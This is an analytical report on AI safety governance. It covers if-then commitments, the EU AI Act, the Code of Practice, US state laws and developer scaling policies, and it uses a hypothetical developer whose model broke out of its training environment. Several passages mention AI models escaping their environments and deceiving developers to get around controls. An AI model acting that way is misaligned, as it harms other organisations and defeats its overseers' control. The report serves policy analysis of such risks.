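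But Karnofsky doesn't conclude that developers should wait. Mature risk management could take decades, as it has in other industries, and good evidence may arrive only after dangerous systems exist. AI companies release products before they fully understand them, and he wants them to develop safety practices the same way, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. One of his examples is Google DeepMind, which in early 2024 published a list of capabilities it would test for and protections that might follow, and called the framework exploratory. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour in such documents and more on how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the open questions.

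When a developer says it doesn't know enough yet, a good answer is to ask for a rough first version, which is usually cheaper than the finished measure. Suppose Developer A could remove a quarter of the hazard for $1 million. Waiting a year would save an expected $400,000, but it would cost an expected $500,000 even if the chance of the loss were only 0.2%. Developer A should therefore buy the rough version now, although it could still defend postponing the $10 million finished measure.

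Early release works less well for safety practices than for products in some respects. Customers usually complain about a faulty product and the company fixes it, but a weak safeguard may go unnoticed until something irreversible happens. Some measures, such as the layout of a data centre, are also expensive to revise. And a company that is free to improve a commitment is usually free to weaken it, perhaps just before the trigger occurs. Outsiders can only judge whether revisions are improvements if the company publishes them with its reasons.

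Karnofsky was also writing in December 2024, when he could describe the main concern as hypothetical future systems. Models that break out of their environments are no longer hypothetical. Developer A in particular can't argue that the hazard is speculative, because its own model reached computers outside its environment.

### Developer A's answer

Developer A might want to postpone two related measures as well as cutting the internet connection. The test gives a different result for each of the three.

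| Measure | Does the hazard exist now? | Time needed | Fair answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the internet connection | Yes, if existing models run in the same environments | Days | It applies now |
| Build offline replacements for the outside resources that researchers use | Not if the connection is already cut | Perhaps months | It can wait until the latest date that still allows the company to finish before the run |
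| Change the training rewards so that the next model learns fewer unsafe shortcuts | Yes, but the change can't help existing models | Depends on the research | It can wait for the next run, if the company prepares it in time |

The hazard already exists if current models still run in the environments, which Developer A's letter doesn't rule out. A break-in at another company would be hard to reverse, and the investigator can't see when the next run begins. The only point in favour of deferral is that the company can disconnect the environments within a few days of getting notice, but it could also easily do so now.

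Comparing the costs leads to the same conclusion. If disconnecting idle or nearly idle environments costs $100,000 in lost work, and waiting has a 40% chance of avoiding that expense, waiting saves an average of $40,000. If the measure would halve the risk of a $1 billion loss, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 0.008% a year, or one in 12,500. After a real incident, Developer A would struggle to show that the chance was so low.

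Developer A could change this result without giving up its plans. It could shut the environments down, move its existing models to systems with no internet access, and agree to tell the investigator before switching anything back on. The hazard would then begin only when work in the environments resumed, and the company could fairly say that the measure did not apply yet. Its position would be much like DuPont's between the shutdown and demolition of its plant, when the CSB kept its recommendations open.

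## Which events trigger safety duties in current AI law?

Developer A's promise would matter less if a law already required the company to protect its training environments. That depends on which event triggers each legal duty. As of December 2026, the trigger in AI laws is most often the release of a model. Duties start earliest in the European Union (EU). A developer must notify the EU within two weeks of learning that it will train a very large model, and the EU's regulator expects the developer to manage the model's risks from the start of pretraining.

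### Size as a trigger in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

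The EU AI Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

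Developers should generally count all the computation that adds to the model's abilities, including computation beyond pretraining, but not computation for testing. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10^24 to generate private training data, and 1.5 × 10^24 for RL. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP reaches the threshold, even though no single stage does.

The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model crosses the threshold of 10^25 or the developer knows that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if the estimate rises above the threshold. Estimates need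 to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith might use as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

This trigger has a big advantage over the one in Developer A's letter because it depends on what the company knows and plans, so it can occur before the run starts. But a notification is not a request for permission, and the run can start before the Commission receives it. The notification mainly has to give the estimated computation and explain how the developer worked it out. If Developer A first made its estimate on 24 September 2027 for a run starting on 1 October, it would have until 8 October, a week after the start, to notify the Commission.

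### Claims that the rules don't apply

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model that needs safeguards still poses a risk. A test based on whether the hazard already exists leads to a similar result.

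If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The CSB's order has no such step for measures closed as "No Longer Applicable".

The EU added a second procedure of this kind in July 2026, for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, a company under investigation can offer commitments. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can make the commitments binding and end its proceedings. It can reopen the proceedings if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information. It can also fine the company for breaking a binding commitment.

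An investigator with these powers could safely close Developer A's file. It would record that the company had no frontier run planned, make the promise to disconnect binding, and reopen the case if the company's plans changed. But it would first have to find out about the change, and the provision on commitments doesn't itself require the company to report one.

### From pretraining to release

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run and to include everything the developer later does to the model, such as RL and updates after release. The developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously during this lifecycle, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before important decisions.

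Whether an RL run is "new" therefore matters much less for Developer A. The Commission would not view the run as creating a new model, but the company's duties for the existing model would continue during it. The company couldn't postpone those duties by calling the run an extension of an earlier one.

The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. So it isn't obvious how a duty can begin with pretraining, when the model may be months from release and might never be released.

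The European Commission largely avoids the problem for models that a developer intends to sell. For example, it expected companies that were already training such models when the rules began to apply in August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. A company places a model on the market when it offers the model through a website, an app, a cloud service or a download. A model that stays inside the company can also count as placed on the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

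A model that maintains the software behind a company's chatbot might well meet this description, while one that only helps researchers test ideas might not. Whether the EU's rules covered the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in would depend on what else OpenAI used it for. The Commission wants to assess these questions case by case.

### Models released before August 2025

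The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

According to the European Commission, the extra time covers such a model throughout its lifecycle. The developer's later updates count as the same model, so a company can apparently keep improving a model from June 2025 without losing the extra time. By December 2026, only eight months of this deferral remain. It ends on the same date for everyone, so no old model is permanently exempt.

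Enforcement also started later than the duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who has to apply the one-third test

Companies often adapt models that others have made, and the AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission considers the company responsible only if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model did.

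For example, suppose Developer A trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 10^25 FLOP. Another company with a copy of the weights then trains the model further.

| Who does the further training | Computation | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The other company | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Developer A remains the provider |
| The other company | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The other company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, and must notify the Commission |
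| Developer A | Any amount | Same model, and Developer A's existing duties continue |

The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the test in the last row applies only to downstream companies, not to the original developer. Developer A therefore can't argue that its next RL run needs no attention because it will use less than a third of the original computation. A run above a third also wouldn't give it a new model with new deadlines.

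If a downstream company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The European Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the model's risks. Few modifications are currently that large, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes those that are as exceptional. But computation is a poor measure of some dangers. For example, undoing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests could take far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission could still find that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly, since the one-third figure is only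 indicative.

The EU has no corresponding number for a developer's own updates. A margin like the 10% in Buhl and colleagues' safety case would provide one.

### What the Code of Practice means by trigger points

A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following an approved code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the same legal duties.

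Signatories to the Code must choose "trigger points" at which they will run lighter tests of a model, such as automated evaluations. They must describe and justify these points in a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and manages systemic risk. The Code suggests defining trigger points by amount of computation, time, stage of development, users' access to the model, the computing power available when the model runs, or "affordances" such as access to tools.

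Developer A could, for example, test a model every four weeks, after each tenth of the planned training, and before giving it a new tool. The last trigger is useful because new tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

These trigger points start tests rather than safeguards. Depending on the results, the developer may have to assess the model more thoroughly and add protections. METR's framework document (2025) also uses trigger points for full evaluations. The Code requires a full assessment at least before release, and again whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Those grounds include new abilities from further training, new tools, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

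Developer A has had such an incident. If it has signed the Code and already sells a related model, it probably has to reassess the risk now, whether or not it plans another training run.

### The Code's deadlines

| Step | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| AI Office's access to the framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
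| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are grounds to think it inadequate |
| Model Report, which gives the risk assessment and the reasons for going ahead | By release |
| Updated report for a deliberate change to a model on sale | Before the developer releases the change |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
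| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of learning that the model was involved |

The AI Office can accept the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

The framework is due too late to cover the start of a training run. If Developer A were new to these rules and notified the Commission on 8 October 2027, its framework would be due on 5 November, five weeks after training began. This gap mainly affects newcomers, because a company that already sells a frontier model should have a framework in place.

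Another rule in the Code comes closer to a hold point for training. Signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable (Samwald et al.). If the risks aren't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the company must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The company writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them. For most risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, and the company must allow a safety margin. It must also give the AI Office its reasons in the Model Report, but for a new model the report may come long after the training in question.

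Under this rule, Developer A could continue training in a connected environment only if it concluded that the risk was acceptable. That would be awkward because one of its models had recently broken out of such an environment.

The Code allows signatories to defer some security measures. Signatories can introduce these measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, and they don't need them for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Deferral is reasonable where the danger grows with capability, but that would not justify leaving out a protection that the company's current models already need.

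### Relief for similar models

Assessing every variant of a model from scratch would be wasteful, so the Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
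- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason to believe, that the risk is materially higher.

The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The second option is a mild form of grandfathering, since an old model can serve as the standard of safety without having gone through the Code's process. But the developer must know the earlier model well and can't use it for comparison if there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

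If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to monitor the model for that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to write a Model Report, which must explain why the model qualifies.

The relief is mostly useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. Developer A's next frontier model would presumably score higher than its predecessors and fail the second condition. The incident would also make it hard to use the model involved as a safe standard for hacking or loss of control.

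### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These rules apply to the finished system based on its purpose, regardless of the size of the training run. Before placing a system on the market, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

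Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Omnibus did not change this definition. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on how to apply it.

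Under the definition, retraining doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider described it in advance and assessed its effects. Otherwise, even a small change can trigger one if it affects compliance. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a vendor's summary, oversimplifies this by giving retraining with new data as an example of a substantial modification.

This arrangement encourages providers to plan changes in advance and spares them a new assessment for every routine update. But a provider can also avoid later assessments by describing its future changes broadly at the start. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve that description before the system goes on sale.

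The dates for these rules changed in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the start date of the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. The Commission had proposed tying the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE. The Commission's version would have made safety duties depend on when other bodies finished their work, much as Tesoro's depended on the American Petroleum Institute. With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready, but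 lawmakers can still move the dates, as they just did by 16 months for stand-alone systems.

High-risk systems already on the market are treated much more leniently than old general-purpose models. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on sale before its rules start to apply needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Act's preamble, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030 according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

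A private employer could therefore use an old hiring system indefinitely without these protections, as long as nobody changes it much. The FAA's original proposal for cockpit recorders would have treated existing airliners the same way. Exempting old AI systems also gives providers a reason to leave them alone, even if a new version would be safer.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so further training can push an existing model past 10^26. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained such a model or started training one.

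Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. These duties apply to the company, so they don't restart with each training run.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model released before 2026 needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" by a percentage or an amount of computation. Each large developer must explain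 in its public framework how it decides what counts, so it largely defines its own trigger.

SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office. Because the deadline depends on the calendar, a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model unreleased. But the state receives the summary after the use has begun, and the developer doesn't need approval to start.

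Incident reporting is narrower than under the EU Code. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident is usually "critical" only if it involves injury, death or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not qualify, although a signatory of the EU Code would probably have to report it within five days.

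California law may still offer Developer A's investigator the most practical way to make the promise binding. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Developer A wrote into its framework that it would disconnect its training environments by a set date, the state could enforce that promise. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its justification.

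New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework, and they must issue a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, which are useful because they happen even when a developer has released nothing and has no training run planned. They can also reveal that the company has forgotten a promise. But like the CSB's yearly contacts, they may come too late to catch a training run.

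### What would reach Developer A before its next run

Suppose Developer A has signed the Code, earns more than $500 million a year, and released a frontier model in the EU and California in early 2026 that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Several duties would apply before its next training run. The EU would require it to keep managing the risks of the model it sells, and the Code would probably require a new assessment because of the incident. California would require it to follow its own framework and report on internal risks. The company would also have to notify the Commission once it knew a new model would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

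The EU's Model Report for a new model and California's transparency report would not be due until release. None of these laws specifically requires Developer A to disconnect its training environments before it starts a run. The strongest legal argument that it must disconnect them now is the EU's continuous duty to reduce systemic risk, but the Commission would have to show that the existing model poses that risk and that disconnection is an appropriate remedy. If Developer A had released its only model before August 2025, it could claim extra time to comply, until August 2027. If it sold nothing in the EU, the AI Act might not apply to it.

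| Law | Triggering event | Duty and timing | Existing models | Does it reach Developer A before the next run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows that it will | Notify the Commission within two weeks | On the market before 2 August 2025: comply by 2 August 2027 | Yes, once the company knows the planned size |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Start of the large pretraining run, for a model on the EU market or intended for it | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain security throughout the lifecycle | Same transition | Yes, for the model it already sells |
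| EU one-third test | Another company's modification takes more than a third of the original computation | That company takes on a provider's duties | Original developer's duties continue | No, it binds only downstream companies |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points chosen by the developer, incidents, material changes and release | Light tests, new assessments, and a Model Report by release | Older models can serve as a standard of safety | Yes, except for the new model's report |
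| EU high-risk rules | Sale of a high-risk system, or a substantial modification | Conformity assessment, under rules that apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change; 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities | No, a training run alone is not a trigger |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; release of a new or substantially modified model | Framework with yearly review; summaries of internal risk, normally every three months; transparency report by release | No transparency report for pre-2026 releases until a substantial modification | Yes, except for the transparency report |
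| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Framework, report at release, and incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | From January 2027, except for the report at release |
| Illinois SB 315 | The passing of a year | Yearly audit | The audit recurs without a new release | Yes, if an audit falls due first |

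## Which triggers have AI developers written into their own policies?

No current law specifically requires Developer A to disconnect its training environments before its next run, so much depends on the company's own safety policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published detailed policies. Their best-known triggers are dangerous abilities rather than events such as a new training run. A safety measure is required once a model has such an ability, whichever run produced it.

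### Why a capability trigger needs a testing schedule

In Holden Karnofsky's weapons example for the Carnegie Endowment, the if-then commitment takes effect once a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer then doesn't deploy or even store the model until it can both keep that advice from users and protect the weights from terrorists.

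People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on this commitment, because it requires nothing until a model has the ability. Karnofsky adds that whether a particular commitment is worthwhile depends on its details, such as which weapons count as catastrophic.

A developer knows when it starts a training run, but it has to test a model to find out whether the model can help build a weapon. It therefore has to decide when to test as well as what to do about the results. If it tests too rarely, it can break an if-then commitment without knowing it.

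### Early policies: testing by computation

The first policies tied tests partly to a model's growth. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), now superseded, called for tests whenever "effective compute" more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Both triggers were part of a broader promise to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability.

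If a model's effective compute grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a rule requiring a test at each doubling produces tests at about 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. If a dangerous ability appears at 4.5 × 10^25, the developer doesn't find it until 8 × 10^25, after effective compute has grown by almost 80%. For the model to be safe between tests, each test has to detect warning signs early enough that a model that passes will stay below the danger level until the next one.

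Anthropic tried to provide such a margin in its first policy, of September 2023, which mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" and required tests every three months. In its review of that first year, kept on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that in one subject area it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. It also said that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence, which meant that nobody could show that the gaps between tests were safe.

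A multiple of compute has real advantages as a trigger. The developer can work out in advance when the next test is due, and an auditor with access to the records can check. But it measures what goes into a model, and abilities can grow for other reasons. In the next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. That version's rules on what to test contain no compute multiple. They apply to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address, such as:

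- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- an existing model under significantly different conditions, for example if OpenAI releases its weights
- a small update that turns out to increase abilities unexpectedly.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the rules apply in unclear cases. This approach is more sensible than counting operations, but much harder for an outsider to check. The last item is also partly circular, because the company may need to test an update to find out whether its abilities have jumped.

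### OpenAI's current thresholds

The April 2025 framework appears to be the latest published version, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was coming. The 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve AI, with two danger levels for each, "High" and "Critical". The levels for hacking are the most relevant to Developer A.

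| Level | What the model can do | What becomes due |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

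OpenAI set a trigger for the Critical level but left the protections, the hardest part of its commitment, unfinished. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It had not yet updated the framework when the trigger was met.

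Both versions usefully allow a forecast to serve as the trigger. In 2023, OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which a better prompting technique leads staff to predict that a model will reach the Critical level in hacking within six months, when its training ends. The company stops training the model until protections are in place. Developer A's 26-week security upgrade would take about six months, so such a forecast could give the developer just enough notice, while a test that found the ability only once the model had it would give none.

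OpenAI has since added triggers that depend on the stage of work. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. These hold points apply even if no test has found a dangerous ability. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to make this a formal requirement.

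### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally contained the strictest form of delay. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions for storing a model as well as deploying it. Anthropic could do either if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if stricter protections were in place and a further assessment had shown that they were enough.

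Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it has kept commitments to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

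The two lists can differ widely, as the row for automated research shows. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

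At that point, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer be able to argue strongly that even a major state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete research projects on extreme security, keep and analyse central records of AI development, assess its models' behaviour, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. These steps would all help, but they would provide much less protection than Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer.

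Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
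- **Protections that one company can't provide.** The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. It considers this level currently impossible and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, and this mostly didn't happen.
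- **Competition.** In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument from unclear thresholds is weaker than it might seem. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter protections anyway, so the trigger still worked inside the company. The thresholds failed as evidence to persuade others. The competition argument is stronger, because if one company paused, a less careful one could take the lead. But almost any developer could use that argument against almost any burdensome measure.

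Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later protections loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. I think that was right, since an honest statement of what a company will do is more useful to an investigator than a pledge the company expects to break. The drawback is that, by Anthropic's account, the old policy pushed it to develop better safeguards, because staff had to treat them as a requirement for launching new models. Anthropic wants its new public goals to provide the same push, but says they are not "hard commitments".

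In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it ultimately rests on trust. He still expected it to have some influence on the company's decisions. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, which gives his objection some support. But some of the changes added outside checks. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Another April revision made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Developer A is likewise free to disconnect its training environments, but that freedom doesn't justify closing its file.

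OpenAI's framework also has a provision about competitors, but a narrower one. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided they remain stronger than the other developer's. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. OpenAI's promise therefore holds until a competitor releases such a model, whereas Anthropic follows its industry recommendations only once it is confident that other developers are doing so.

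### How Anthropic closes its own goals

Anthropic publishes its goals, with target dates, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and moves old ones to an archive. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives each goal's earlier wording, the date of each change and the company's explanation. This is a rare public record of a developer closing its own safety measures. The table compares Anthropic's decisions with the CSB's categories, but only approximately, because Anthropic doesn't use those categories.

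| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic recorded | Nearest CSB status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an internal method of breaking its safeguards that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Acceptable Action |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; in May, the company decided not to set a follow-up goal | Acceptable Action |
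| Propose policies for governments | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete as of 8 July | Acceptable Action |
| Study isolated networks | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Acceptable Alternative Action |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Partly Acceptable Action, partly Reconsidered |

The goal on breaking safeguards was the easiest to judge, because Anthropic had said in advance how it would measure success. Its automated system had to do at least as well as the people who compete for rewards by getting past the company's biological weapons filters. It won 23 of 24 comparisons and drew the other. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, but an outside reviewer could repeat them.

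The network study concerned what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside world. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until 1 April to choose some ambitious security projects. It chose the network study as one of them and set a target date of 15 May for an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs. On 5 May, it moved the target to 30 September.

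Anthropic said it wanted to use the staff and resources for broader security improvements, which it expected to improve safety more. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. This is a fairly good way to postpone a measure, because the company announced the delay before the deadline, said what it would do instead, and set a new date. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The company's doubts may have been a good reason to finish the study.

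The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the document, assess its models' behaviour, and test its safety arguments thoroughly. In October it reported that the data check had found nothing beyond what its existing reviews caught, so it had stopped running the check routinely. It had tested its safety arguments, but less extensively than intended. It retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

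Stopping a check that duplicates another is reasonable, and a recent repeat also found nothing. But the testing of the safety arguments fell short, and Anthropic didn't say that this work had become unnecessary. An investigator would probably have split the goal, closing the part on training data and keeping the other part open with a new date. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic promises to try to avoid weakening goals because it "simply can't execute" them. Without knowing why the testing fell short, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic weakened this goal for that reason.

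Anthropic had already changed the trigger in the same goal in July 2026. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when a model trained on the updated text is deployed, internally or externally. Anthropic described this as a clarification.

Suppose the company changes its internal text on 1 March and first deploys a model trained on it, for internal work, on 1 August. It would have to publish the change by 30 May under the old wording, but not until 30 October under the new. If it never deployed such a model, the new wording would never require it to publish the change.

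A good argument for the new trigger is that an internal draft doesn't affect anyone if no working model has learned from it. The trigger also covers internal deployment, so Anthropic can't avoid it by keeping a model unreleased. But outsiders now learn of a change later, possibly after Anthropic has trained and tested a model on it. The 90-day rule is the only part of the retired goal that Anthropic has said it will definitely keep.

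### Internal use before the checks are finished

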